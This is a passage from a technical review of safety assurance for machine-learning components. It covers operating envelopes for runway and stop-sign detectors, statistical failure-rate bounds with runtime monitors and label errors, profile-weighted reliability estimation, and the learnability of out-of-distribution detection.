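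Dario and colleagues discarded the images outside the cone, but that doesn't show that the proportions of the remaining images match real landings. The 64% is also an upper limit, because the dataset doesn't record weather or lighting for each image.

Problems with the test images are more serious, because the performance claim depends on those images. Cappi and colleagues assumed that the test set faithfully represents the envelope, and judged the training set by comparing it with the test set. Dario and colleagues found that the test set also contained images outside the envelope. Even perfect agreement between the two sets would prove little, since the same program generated most of the images in both. Cappi and colleagues leave for future work whether synthetic images represent what a camera will see in flight.

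Some engineers would require only the test set to be representative. Delseny and colleagues say this proposal is very controversial within their working group. Developers who follow it may discover weak training data late, when it is expensive to correct. Whether or not the training set must also be representative, the LARD test set needs better evidence of representativeness than its resemblance to the training set.

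### From conditions in the world to properties of the data

The runway detector receives pixels, not distances or weather reports, so the developer has to translate each condition into a property of the image. The geometric conditions translate almost exactly. In the standard camera model, a point X in the world appears at the pixel x given by

x ∝ K [R | t] X,

where R and t encode the aircraft's attitude and position, and K encodes the camera's focal length and image centre. It follows that a runway of width w at distance d appears about f × w / d pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 2,000, a runway 45 metres wide covers 18 pixels at 5 kilometres and 180 pixels at 500 metres. A developer can check the dataset for both sizes. Cappi and colleagues did so and found only a few images with very large runways, which they warn may bias the model when the aircraft is close.

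Weather is harder to translate into image properties. Cappi and colleagues suggest contrast and brightness, but several conditions can produce the same contrast. Under Koschmieder's law, a standard approximation in optics, fog reduces the contrast of a dark object against the sky to a fraction exp(−3.9 d/V) of its original value, where d is the distance to the object and V is the visibility. An object 5 kilometres away in 10-kilometre visibility keeps about 14% of its contrast, as does one 1 kilometre away in 2-kilometre visibility. A contrast limit therefore can't distinguish a distant object in thin haze from a nearby one in fog, and a dirty lens might reduce contrast past the same limit in perfect weather. A single figure for the whole image also doesn't show where contrast is low, and a fog bank over the far end of the runway may barely change the average.

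The developer should keep both descriptions. Pilots need the visibility limit because they have to decide, before the system takes a picture, whether to use it, while a monitor that receives only images needs the contrast limit. The developer also needs evidence linking the two limits, such as pictures taken at measured visibilities and distances.

Numbers also don't describe what an image shows. Cappi and colleagues address this by asking experts to sort visible features by how much a person relies on them. The runway's shape and main markings are essential. The control tower and tyre marks may help, but the model should work without them. The colour of the surrounding vegetation should have no effect. Engineers can then use explainability methods to find out which features the model relied on, and a model that depended on the vegetation would need correcting. The sorting has to change with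 distance, because a motorway has a similar shape to a runway and the markings that distinguish them are too small to see from several kilometres away.

### How much of the envelope the data cover

EASA suggests assessing coverage by dividing the envelope into boxes, each covering one interval of every parameter, and counting the data points in each box. Ten intervals for each of the six landing parameters give a million boxes, and 7,868 images can fill fewer than 1% of them. Three intervals give only 729 boxes, with an average of about 11 images per box, but each box spans almost a nautical mile of distance, within which the apparent size of the runway can change severalfold.

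Software testers often cover every pair of values instead. Ten intervals for each of six parameters give 15 pairs of parameters and 1,500 combinations, which 7,868 images could plausibly cover. Such a test set could reveal that the detector fails when a steep angle and a large roll occur together. It might miss a failure that also requires a particular distance.

Coverage in this sense does not show whether conditions appear in the right proportions. For simple parameters such as altitude or brightness, EASA lists standard statistical tests, including the chi-square and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, that compare the data with the specified distribution. Applied to one parameter at a time, these tests would not distinguish data in which dusk and rain are independent from data in which it often rains at dusk, because dusk and rain each have a 20% share in both cases. EASA also warns that such parameters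 may not describe images in enough detail, since nobody can list every possible background. It expects developers to combine several methods and, in most cases, to rely on extensive expert judgement.

### Choosing the parameters that matter

Every parameter added to the envelope multiplies the number of boxes it is divided into, so the developer needs a reason to include one parameter and leave out another. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, base this choice on possible accidents, using a self-parking car as their example.

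One method of specifying an automated car's operating envelope starts by listing the car's abilities and what each depends on. Detecting an obstacle, for instance, depends on the weather, the light and the angle of the sun. The method then uses a fault tree to trace the combinations of events that could cause a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian, and links each basic event to measurable conditions. Rain, fog, snow and light affect whether the car detects the pedestrian, while a wet or snow-covered surface affects whether it stops in time. Finally, the method assigns values to these conditions. Its heaviest class of fog, for example, has a visibility below 60 metres.

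A fault tree is a better basis for an envelope than a list of whatever the car's sensors can measure, because every parameter comes with an argument for including it. But a fault tree contains only causes that engineers have thought of. Delseny and colleagues mention a classifier of wolves and huskies that relied on the snow in the background. An engineer listing the ways such a classifier could fail might have left out snow, because it has nothing to do with whether an animal is a wolf.

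Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also refine their limits automatically, by fitting decision trees to simulated drives. The resulting rules can express dependencies, such as a speed limit that applies only in certain light. The rules can also contradict each other, as two do in the published example, so people must review them. Under certain conditions of light, fog and sun, one rule excludes all speeds above 43.79 km/h. Under the same conditions, another admits speeds above 56.64 km/h if the rain value is at most 1.84, so a car driving at 60 km/h in dry weather is both inside and outside its envelope.

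### The objection that the envelope cannot be specified

Dario and colleagues point out that engineers mostly use learned models because they can't fully specify the operational domain. Delseny and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the word "pedestrian". A dictionary defines it as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" includes them, but someone then has to define a person in terms of pixels.

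A manufacturer can't formally define what a pedestrian looks like in an image, but it can measure the light, the rain and the speed of the car. The usefulness of an operating envelope based on these conditions depends on how much of the variation in the model's errors they explain. If most errors happen in the dark, requiring a minimum light level would prevent most of them, but limits on light, rain or speed won't help if the errors depend on the pedestrian's clothing or posture.

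Developers can specify a partial envelope and set its limits conservatively. Suppose a detector works down to a visibility of 1,000 metres and the visibility sensor can read up to 20% too high. The developer sets the limit at a reading of 1,200 metres, so that the true visibility is never below 1,000. The system is then unavailable on some days when it would have worked. This approach works best where people control how the data are produced. Delseny and colleagues cite a set of nearly 90,000 mammograms, all taken of the same part of the body with a calibrated procedure. The remaining variation comes mainly from known factors such as age and body size, which developers can sample deliberately. For video from an open road, they consider a similar approach futile unless developers severely restrict the envelope.

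Data can also define parts of the envelope that can't be described in words. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai and Adibhatla, 2023) describes the envelope through its parameters and the categories of data that a component can meet in operation. Delseny and colleagues go further and treat the dataset as part of the specification, so it must meet the same demands for correctness and completeness as a written requirement.

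Data can fill gaps in a written envelope but can't replace it. If the LARD images had defined the landing envelope, all 12,212 would have been inside it by definition, and nobody could have discovered that 4,344 show the runway from positions or attitudes outside the approach cone. Delseny and colleagues add that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. For images, they expect at most to detect some cases in which a dataset is not representative.

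The developer can also begin with a small envelope and extend it in stages. The landing project did this when it moved from clear daylight to simulated weather. EASA likewise expects developers to define the ODD iteratively, and suggests that they could stop when the model meets certain performance requirements. Success in one stage is little evidence of success in the next, so the developer has to collect evidence about the new conditions before extending the envelope. For instance, a thousand safe landings in sunshine don't show that the detector works in rain, but the developer can test this by running the detector in rain while the pilots land without it.

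The best of these options seems to be starting with a conservative written envelope and extending it in stages, using data to test its limits and find omissions. This approach leaves some variation unspecified, and there the assurance case has to rely on statistical evidence and safeguards outside the model.

### Components that accept open-ended text

All three replies depend on having at least a few measurable conditions that predict what the inputs will look like. No set of numbers determines what a person will type in the way that six numbers determine where a runway appears in an image. A developer can limit a message's length or language, but two short English questions can still differ widely in difficulty and risk. Delseny and colleagues explain that showing representativeness requires comparing distributions in a space where distances reflect meaning, which neither raw text nor raw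 images provide. EASA's 2024 paper leaves large language models to later issues.

A rule about subject matter, such as "questions about aircraft maintenance only", is easy to write but hard to enforce. No instrument measures the subject of a question, so the monitor will probably be another learned model, with its own errors and its own operating envelope. Users may also rephrase a refused question until the system answers it, which changes the input distribution.

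Work from 2025 and 2026 therefore puts more weight on what surrounds the model. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer independent safeguards, which suggests that the specification should state what the model's output is allowed to cause. The 2026 paper on cyber-physical systems with foundation models emphasises the guarantees a component makes to neighbouring components, which a developer can state without describing every input. Lee, Zhu and colleagues treat a change of model as a reason to review the assurance case, so the specification should also name the model version.

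For example, an assistant might help mechanics find instructions in an aircraft manual. Its developer could specify the users (licensed mechanics), the task (finding a passage), the permitted output (an exact quotation with its page number, or no answer) and the model version. The assistant would have no power to order parts or sign off work. A simple program could compare each quotation with the manual and block any that didn't match, whatever the mechanic had typed.

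The check would catch invented instructions but not a genuine quotation about the wrong engine. To claim that such mistakes are rare, the developer needs to know which questions mechanics ask and how often. The developer could get these proportions from trial logs, sorted by aircraft type and task. The claim would hold only while mechanics kept asking similar questions.

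## Statistical evidence: what test results support inside and outside the envelope

Testing a component on a representative sample from its operating envelope gives an upper bound on its failure rate there. An assurance case needs a bound on the failure rate in use, where some inputs come from outside the envelope. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) account for inputs from inside and outside the envelope in one calculation, which also includes the effects of runtime monitors and wrong test labels.

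Kläs and colleagues use the example of a component that decides whether a camera image shows a stop sign. The dangerous failure is to miss a sign without warning the rest of the car that the answer may be wrong. The probability of this failure must be below 0.002, a target that would come from an analysis of the whole vehicle. The team wants to show with confidence 0.9999 that the component meets it. The operating envelope is public streets in Germany. The numbers are illustrative, and Kläs and colleagues left trials on real applications for later.

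### Testing inside the envelope

In the simplest case, the car never leaves the envelope, every test label is right and the component gives no warnings. The team tests the component on 100,000 stop-sign images representative of German streets. To meet the target, the component must miss the sign in fewer than 149 images. If its true miss rate were exactly 0.002, it would miss 200 on average, and it would miss fewer than 149 less than once in 10,000 such tests.

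This calculation treats the images as independent. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that dependence can leave 2,000 observations with far less information than 2,000 independent trials. If the 100,000 images showed 5,000 signs in 20 frames each, and the component got either all or none of a sign's frames right, the team would have only 5,000 independent results and couldn't allow a single missed sign. At a miss rate of 0.002, it would expect ten missed signs, but the chance of seeing at most one would be about 1 in 2,000, which is above the limit of 1 in 10,000 for a confidence of 0.9999.

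### Inputs from outside the envelope

The car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its stop signs. Let q be the probability that an input lies outside the envelope, and p the upper confidence limit on the miss rate inside it. There are infinitely many possible inputs outside the envelope and no way to sample them representatively, so Kläs and colleagues assume the worst, that the component fails on all of them. Then

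miss rate in use ≤ p(1 − q) + q.

With q = 0.0005, the target of 0.002 requires p ≤ (0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.0015. In the test on 100,000 images, the permitted number of misses falls from 148 to about 106.

If q is larger than the target, the right-hand side exceeds the target even when p is zero, so no test result can support the claim, however many images the team uses. For the stop-sign component, this happens when more than one sign in 500 lies outside the envelope. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a statistical certificate for AI systems that has the same restriction. The certificate puts an upper limit on the failure probability only inside a specified domain, and the system needs a runtime check to flag inputs from outside it.

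The worst-case assumption may be far too pessimistic. French stop signs look much like German ones, so a component trained in Germany would probably recognise most of them. But an untested expectation can't go into the formula. If the manufacturer wants credit for French signs, it can collect a representative sample of them, test the component on it and add France to the envelope.

The probability q also changes with time. Kläs and colleagues treat it as only increasing, because sign designs, buildings and road users drift away from what the test images show. They estimate it from fleet data on where cars have been, past rates of sign replacement and expert judgement. The argument therefore holds only for a limited time. If q grew by 0.0005 a year from zero, a component with p = 0.001 would meet the target for two years, after which the manufacturer would need new evidence, even if the component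 had not changed.

### Credit for runtime detection

A miss that a monitor flags does not count against the target. Let d be the share of misses inside the envelope that the monitor flags, and s the share of out-of-scope inputs that a second check flags. The formula becomes

miss rate in use ≤ p(1 − q − d) + q(1 − s).

The team can measure d on the test images, which yield about 200 misses at a miss rate near 0.002. In the example, the monitor flags 85 of them (42.5%), and the lower confidence limit is about 30%. Setting d = 0.30 and s = 0 relaxes the requirement on p from 0.0015 to 0.0021.

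A better component makes d harder to establish, because it produces fewer failures from which to estimate it. If the test had produced only 20 misses and the monitor had flagged 8 of them, the lower limit at the same confidence would be about 8%. The formula also omits the false alarm rate, so a monitor that flagged every image would achieve d = 1 and satisfy the target, even though the car could never rely on its camera. The safety case therefore has to limit false alarms separately.

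Kläs and colleagues use a location check for out-of-scope inputs. They assume that half of these inputs arise because the car is outside Germany, and that satellite positioning detects this in 99% of cases, so s = 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. This relaxes the requirement on p again, to about 0.0025.

The location check relaxes the limit that q sets, but detecting misses inside the envelope does not. Even a component with a flawless test result needs q(1 − s) to stay below the target. With s = 0.495, the manufacturer can tolerate a q of almost 0.4%. s would have to be at least 80% if 1% of inputs were out of scope, and at least 96% if 5% were.

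### Why a learned detector gets no credit

A learned out-of-distribution detector might flag a French street just as well as satellite positioning does, and might also flag a redesigned sign, which satellite positioning can't detect. Kläs and colleagues recommend using such detectors but consider it questionable to assign them a number in the argument.

Their reason is a lack of data. The developer has a representative sample from inside the envelope and can use it to measure how often the detector raises a false alarm. Measuring how often it catches out-of-scope inputs would require a representative sample of everything outside, which doesn't exist. A score on a chosen set of strange images can be used to compare two detectors, but not to estimate s. Some proofs establish the stronger result that no detector can succeed in certain settings.

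The location check avoids this difficulty because it covers one named cause. Engineers can work out how often cars leave the country and how often satellite positioning fails near a border. The same reasoning would justify giving a learned detector credit for a named cause that the developer can sample. If the manufacturer collected representative images of French streets and the detector flagged 90% of them, the manufacturer could use a lower confidence limit on that figure, but only for France. For causes that nobody has thought of, s would still be set to 0, and the detector would serve as what Kläs and colleagues call the last line of defence.

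The credit for the location check depends on the assumption that half of the out-of-scope inputs come from abroad. If the true share is a tenth, s falls to 0.099 and the requirement on p tightens from 0.0025 to about 0.0022.

### Label errors in the test evidence

If an annotator and the component both overlook a stop sign behind a branch, the test records a dangerous failure as a correct answer. Kläs and colleagues assume that every label error hides such a failure, and add the label error rate to the measured miss rate. They reject the assumption that the miss rate is the same on wrongly labelled images as on the others, because images that are hard to label are often also hard for the model. They suggest estimating the label error rate from how often several annotators agree.

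With a label error rate of 0.001, the simplest test permits fewer than 64 misses, down from fewer than 149. The table gives the requirement on p at each step. The last column uses a stricter calculation, explained below.

| Evidence included | Perfect labels | Label errors of 0.001 | Label errors, no monitor credit for hidden misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| + out-of-scope probability of 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
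| + detection of 30% of misses | 0.0021 | 0.0011 | 0.0007 |
| + location check | 0.0025 | 0.0015 | 0.0011 |

In the third column, the monitor gets credit for flagging 30% of the misses hidden by label errors. But the team measured that 30% on misses the test had revealed. Hidden misses are by assumption ones that people overlooked, and the monitor may overlook them as well. Without this credit, the formula becomes

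miss rate in use ≤ p(1 − q − d) + e(1 − q) + q(1 − s),

where e is the label error rate and p now refers to the misses visible in the test. The requirement with all the evidence included tightens from 0.0015 to 0.0011. The stricter version is the safer one to use until somebody has corrected a sample of labels and measured the monitor on the misses this uncovers.

In the test-only case, label errors limit what the results can support in the same way as out-of-scope inputs. If 0.2% of the labels are wrong, the worst-case assumption accounts for all the error the target allows, so even a perfect test score can't show that the target is met. Relabelling the test set can therefore be more useful than enlarging it.

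Checking every label by hand takes a lot of work, so developers increasingly use a language model to judge whether an output is a failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) corrects for the judge's mistakes by having people audit a random share of its labels. Every true failure must have some chance of being audited, or a kind of failure that the judge never recognises would go undetected. In the paper's experiment, testing could stop after 3,045 sessions with perfect labels, while automated labels with audits required 6,291 sessions under one scheme and 8,943 under another. Automated labelling therefore saved human work but needed two to three times as many test runs. Auditing also shows the developer how many failures the label errors hide, which adding the whole label error rate does not.

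### Checking the derivation

The probability of an unnoticed miss inside the envelope is p(1 − q)(1 − d), but the published formula for runtime detection uses p(1 − q − d). This understates the probability by p × d × q and so slightly overstates the monitor's effectiveness. In the example, the difference is 0.002 × 0.30 × 0.0005, or 3 in 10 million, and changes none of the rounded results. It would matter if q and d were both large. With q = 10% and d = 90%, the published formula gives zero, while the exact one gives 9% of p.

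The final claim depends on five estimates: the miss rate, the monitor's detection rate, the out-of-scope probability, the location check's detection rate and the label error rate. If each estimate's confidence limit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 5 in 10,000, so the guaranteed joint confidence is 0.9995. A developer who wants 0.9999 overall can require 0.99998 confidence for each limit. In the simplest test, this lowers the permitted number of misses by only about five.

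A larger problem is that some of the five estimates come from expert judgment rather than samples. Kläs and colleagues ask experts to be pessimistic enough to match the stated confidence level. To justify 0.9999, an expert's upper limits would have to be too low at most once in 10,000 estimates, and no expert has a record long enough to check that. The safety case should report the 0.9999 for the test results only, and show separately how the conclusion changes if q is two or five times as large. With perfect labels, doubling q to 0.001 leaves the component a requirement of about 0.0021, and multiplying it by five to 0.0025 leaves about 0.0011. With label errors included, the stricter formula leaves no room for misses when q is 0.0025.

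### Reliability cell by cell

Kläs and colleagues use one miss rate for the whole envelope, which is valid only for the mix of inputs in the test set. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, keep the mix separate. They divide the input space into m small cells, estimate the failure rate λᵢ in each cell and the probability Opᵢ that the next input falls into it, and add up the products:

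λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ.

The probabilities Opᵢ are the operational profile, and λ is the probability that the model misclassifies the next input.

The overall miss rate depends on how often each cell occurs in use. For example, a stop-sign recogniser misses 0.05% of signs in one cell, where signs are in full view, and 1.5% in another, where they are partly hidden. For a delivery firm in a city centre, where 10% of the signs are partly hidden, the miss rate is 0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 1.5% = 0.195%. For a firm in a leafy suburb, where the share is 30%, it is 0.485%. With the same software, only the first firm meets a target of 0.2%. The manufacturer can calculate the second figure without a new test because the rates within the cells have not changed.

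Zhao and colleagues use much smaller cells. Their main example is a set of points in a square with sides of length 1, which Siemens Mobility published as a challenge in assessing AI. Each point belongs to one of two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. The method has four steps.

1. **Divide the square.** Every cell has to be small enough that all the points in it have the same right answer. From the distances between points of different classes, the team estimated that a size of just over 0.004 was safe, and cut the square into 250 × 250 cells.
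2. **Estimate the profile.** Kernel density estimation places a smooth hump on each data point and adds the humps together. The height of the result at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's area, gives Opᵢ.
3. **Estimate the failure rates.** The data points in a cell supply its right answer. The team then runs the model on random points from the cell and counts the wrong answers. If a cell contains data points of both classes, its failure rate is set to 1. If it contains no data, the majority answer of the model itself serves as the right answer.
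4. **Combine the estimates.** The formula gives λ, and a second formula adds up the uncertainties in all the cells to give an upper confidence limit.

The team also tried the method on two artificial sets of points and on two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (photographs of ten kinds of object).

| Data | Ordinary test error | Average over cells, unweighted | λ, weighted by the profile |
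|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Artificial, sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Artificial, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

The last two columns show the effect of the profile. For the Siemens points, most errors happen near the border between the classes, where inputs are also most common, so the weighting raises the failure rate by almost two thirds. On CIFAR10 the estimated profile is nearly flat and the weighting changes little.

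The gap between the first and last columns is harder to accept. The method assumes that the data are a random sample from the profile, in which case the ordinary test error is already a fair estimate of λ. For the sparse points, that error is almost ten times the method's estimate. Zhao and colleagues explain that models trained on such simple points are very robust, meaning that small changes to an input rarely alter the answer. Another likely cause is that the method labels empty cells by the model's own majority vote. If the model gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell, that answer is counted as correct and the estimated failure rate there is zero. This would also explain why the gap is smallest for the dense points, which leave fewer cells empty. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the vote fails in regions where the model does very badly, and suggest paying people to label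 those. Until that is done, a developer shouldn't use this estimate to claim a lower failure rate than the ordinary test supports.

The published upper confidence limits also need checking. For the Siemens points, the results table gives a mean of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and a limit of 0.004899. The stated formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the mean, which would give about 0.0088. The printed limit matches the mean plus 1.96 times the listed variance, so either the limit is wrong or the variance column contains standard deviations.

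If they are standard deviations, the limit lies within 0.2% of the estimate, which is implausibly close. The uncertainty formula treats the errors in different cells as independent, but the humps in step 2 are about 50 cells wide. One unusual cluster of data points therefore distorts the estimated profile in thousands of neighbouring cells, and these errors don't cancel out. Zhao and colleagues say the independence assumption is hard to justify in practice, but they keep it because it makes the mathematics manageable.

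### Images have too many cells

An MNIST image has 784 pixels. Dividing each pixel's brightness into just two ranges would give 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, too many to examine. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a network to compress each image into 8 numbers (16 for CIFAR10), estimated the profile in that smaller space, and examined only the most probable cells. They then measured how often the model failed on slightly altered versions of images from those cells. Evaluating the cells one after another would take about 20 hours for MNIST (170,000 cells at 0.43 seconds each) and about 43 hours for CIFAR10 (23,000 cells at 6.74 seconds each).

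To be safe, a developer can assume that the model always fails in the cells left out. Zhao and colleagues mention examining enough cells to cover 99% of the profile, but under that assumption the remaining 1% adds one percentage point to λ, five times the stop-sign target of 0.2%. To support that target, the developer has to examine cells that cover more than 99.8% of the profile. Untested cells inside the envelope have the same effect in the formula as inputs from outside it.

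The high failure rates for images also depend on how the team altered them. The method assumes that all inputs in a small region, or cell, are equally likely, which amounts to adding random noise to the pixels. Real images differ in lighting, blur and viewpoint. A model may therefore fail on noise that no camera produces, or pass the noise test but fail on images taken in drizzle. Zhao and colleagues list realistic variation within a cell as an unsolved problem.

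The journal version of the method, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, replaces the most probable cells with a random sample. It picks images from the dataset, measures the failure rate in a small region around each, and averages these rates with weights from the estimated profile. This appears to count the profile twice if the dataset already follows it, because the method picks common inputs more often and also gives them more weight. In the city-centre example, 10 of every 100 images would show partly hidden signs. Weighting each of these by 0.1 and each of the other 90 by 0.9 cuts the hidden signs' share of the total weight from 10% to 1.2%, and the estimated miss rate from 0.195% to 0.068%. The plain average is correct if the dataset follows the profile; otherwise, the right weight for each input is its probability in operation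 divided by its probability in the dataset.

The same paper tests the method on a simulated underwater vehicle, which had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage, and on a real ground robot, which had to recognise five kinds of traffic sign. Both used a standard object detector, which the team trained once in the ordinary way and once with adversarial training, in which the model also learns from images altered to mislead it. Adversarial training lowered the underwater vehicle's estimated failure rate. On the ground robot, it reduced the detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the team warns that such a loss can outweigh the gain in robustness. These estimates cover only classification, so the claims about where an object is, how quickly the robot detects it and whether the robot keeps track of it remain open.

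A developer can't judge from an estimate of λ alone whether λ is low enough. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes this kind of reliability modelling as bottom-up, because it starts from data and trained models. The journal version adds a top-down analysis. For the underwater vehicle, the team listed hazards such as coming too close to an oil rig, traced them through a fault tree to misclassifications, and proposed human divers as the standard of comparison. The team found that data on the divers' performance may be lacking and urged the industry to start collecting it.

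### Estimating the operational profile

A balanced training set is a poor estimate of the profile, so the journal version suggests building a separate operational dataset from the records of earlier products, simulations and expert adjustments. The images in this dataset need no labels, so a team can collect far more of them than labelled test images.

Errors in the profile carry over into the result. If the city-centre firm observes 1,000 signs and finds 100 partly hidden, the true share could plausibly be between 8.1% and 11.9%. The miss rate is then between about 0.17% and 0.22%, a range that includes the target, even if the rates in the two cells are known exactly. The journal version leaves this uncertainty out of its confidence limits for images, assuming it is negligible. That assumption seems wrong for a new product, whose profile is often the least certain part of the argument. The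 paper also suggests updating the profile during operation and testing for sudden changes.

Weaknesses can differ enormously in how often they cause failures in use. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Zhao notes that one test can both find weaknesses and estimate reliability if developers test difficult cases more often than they occur in use and reweight the results.

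### Updating the estimate from field data

*CUBICS* uses larger cells that engineers can name, such as heavy rain with low wind at night. While a component runs in shadow mode, where its outputs have no effect on the vehicle, each success or failure updates the estimate for the cell in which it occurred. With an even prior, the expected failure rate after f failures in n trials is (f + 1) / (n + 2), and the remaining uncertainty is 2 / (n + 2).

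Suppose a sign recogniser has missed 18 of 9,998 signs in dry weather and 1 of 8 in heavy rain. Its estimated failure rates are 0.19% and 20%, with uncertainties of 0.02% and 20%. Pooling all the data would give 0.20% and hide that almost nothing is known about heavy rain. If the vehicle then moves to a region where 10% of signs appear in heavy rain, the weighted estimate is 2.2%. Much of that figure reflects a lack of data rather than proven failures, and the developer can use it to decide where to collect data next. The prior used here assigns a 50% failure rate to a situation with no data, which is milder than the worst case that Kläs and colleagues assume outside the envelope.

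If the vehicle assigns a 70% probability to rain, *CUBICS* counts a failure as 0.7 of a failure in rain and 0.3 in dry weather. This is reasonable for a single event, but over time it makes the two conditions look more alike than they are. The method also multiplies separate probabilities for rain, wind and time of day, so it ignores any dependence between them.

### Profiles for language models

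*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies profile-based reliability to language models. Zhao describes its measure as the probability of completing a stated number of future tasks without a failure, when the tasks are drawn independently from the operational profile. With a failure rate of 0.2% per task, the probability of completing 1,000 tasks without a failure is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5%. Someone who runs 1,000 tasks may therefore find that rate unacceptable, even though it sounds low for a single task.

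Each term in the calculation is harder to define for a chatbot than for a stop-sign recogniser. Resolving one billing dispute may take several messages, so the developer must decide where a task begins and ends, and whether handing the customer to a person counts as a failure. Two users may judge the same answer differently. Earlier messages in a conversation affect later answers, which undermines the assumption of independence, and rewording a question can change the answer even though the task is the same. Zhao proposes a research programme on these problems and says nobody has yet validated the combined method. For now, a developer can best defend a failure rate for a narrowly specified assistant, measured on a sample of its users' real requests.

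## Mathematical results: when a violated assumption can be detected

Kläs and colleagues gave learned out-of-distribution detectors no numerical credit in their stop-sign argument, because nobody can draw a representative sample of everything outside the operating envelope. Later mathematical work showed that in some settings no amount of training data would make such a detector reliable. Other results give guarantees that a developer can use in an assurance case if certain assumptions about the inputs hold.

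### Training a detector on in-scope inputs only

Let D_in be the distribution of inputs inside the envelope, such as images from German streets, and D_out the distribution of inputs outside it. If a detector rejects 100 of 10,000 independent images from D_in, its false alarm rate is about 1%, give or take 0.2 percentage points, but its detection rate on D_out could still be anything from 0 to 100%.

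For example, one detector might reject the darkest 1% of German images and another the brightest 1%. Both have the same false alarm rate. The first might catch a failed headlamp and the second a snowfield, but we can't tell from the German images which to prefer.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when a detector can learn to do well from such one-sided data. Their journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), calls the problem learnable if some algorithm, trained only on data from D_in, approaches the lowest achievable error as its training set grows. The same algorithm must do this for every pair of D_in and D_out the developer considers possible.

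If every pair of distributions is possible, the problem is not learnable, because the two may overlap. Suppose 10% of German images show only road and trees, and so do 50% of foreign images. If accepting a foreign image is as bad as rejecting a German one, the detector should accept these images when less than a sixth of all inputs are foreign, and reject them otherwise. It cannot learn either the 50% or the share of foreign inputs from German training images.

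Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, the problem remains unlearnable for detectors of limited complexity that can accept infinitely many inputs, which include typical neural networks. For fully connected networks, it becomes learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but this offers little practical help, because even for 784-pixel images with 256 brightness levels, the number of possible images has 1,889 digits.

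Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, removed the limit on complexity and allowed the number of training images needed to depend on the unknown distribution. The problem was still unlearnable when they assumed only that in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs don't overlap. A finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and out-of-distribution inputs could lie in any of them. The table shows which further assumptions help.

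| What the developer knows, besides no overlap | Learnable? | Can the developer know in advance how many examples are enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | No | No |
| The two regions are more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the in-distribution region has a known maximum size |
| One of the two distributions has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| The in-distribution region is convex (it has no dents or holes) | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
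| The region is convex and the distribution has a density | Yes | No |

Because the distance τ is known, a simple detector can accept an input if it lies within τ of a training example and reject it otherwise. This detector never accepts an out-of-distribution input, and its false alarm rate falls as the training examples fill the region.

Filling the region can take an enormous number of examples. Suppose each input consists of 8 numbers between 0 and 1, τ is 0.1, and the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any one number. The region then divides into 100 million cells of width 0.1, and any input that shares a cell with a training example is accepted. By this argument, guaranteeing an expected false alarm rate of at most 1% for every possible D_in takes about 3.7 billion examples. Real data usually occupy few of the cells, so a much smaller number may be enough, but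 a developer who relies on this needs evidence for it.

A distance between the two regions is plausible if the out-of-distribution inputs are images from a covered lens, but not if they are foreign stop signs, since a German sign and a French one can produce almost the same pixels when seen from far away. Fang and colleagues likewise find that detection is learnable when the unfamiliar images differ clearly in content and style, and conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere. This is another reason to claim detection only of named causes, such as a covered lens.

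### Two worlds with the same images

A developer who can't detect every unusual input could instead estimate the component's error rate from unlabeled operational images, but for an arbitrary classifier this requires assumptions about the shift from test to operational data. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that without such assumptions, even perfect knowledge of the test distribution and of the operational images is insufficient. The assumptions must also leave only one possible relation between operational images and correct answers.

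In an invented example, a component finds every visible stop sign, misses every hidden one and never reports a sign that isn't there. An image with a hidden sign looks just like an image without a sign. In operation, the share of images with a visible sign rises from 40% to 64%. This could happen because more images contain signs or because fewer signs are hidden.

| Share of images | Test set | World A | World B |
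|---|---|---|---|
| Visible sign | 40% | 64% | 64% |
| Hidden sign (missed) | 10% | 16% | 6% |
| No sign | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Error rate | 10% | 16% | 6% |

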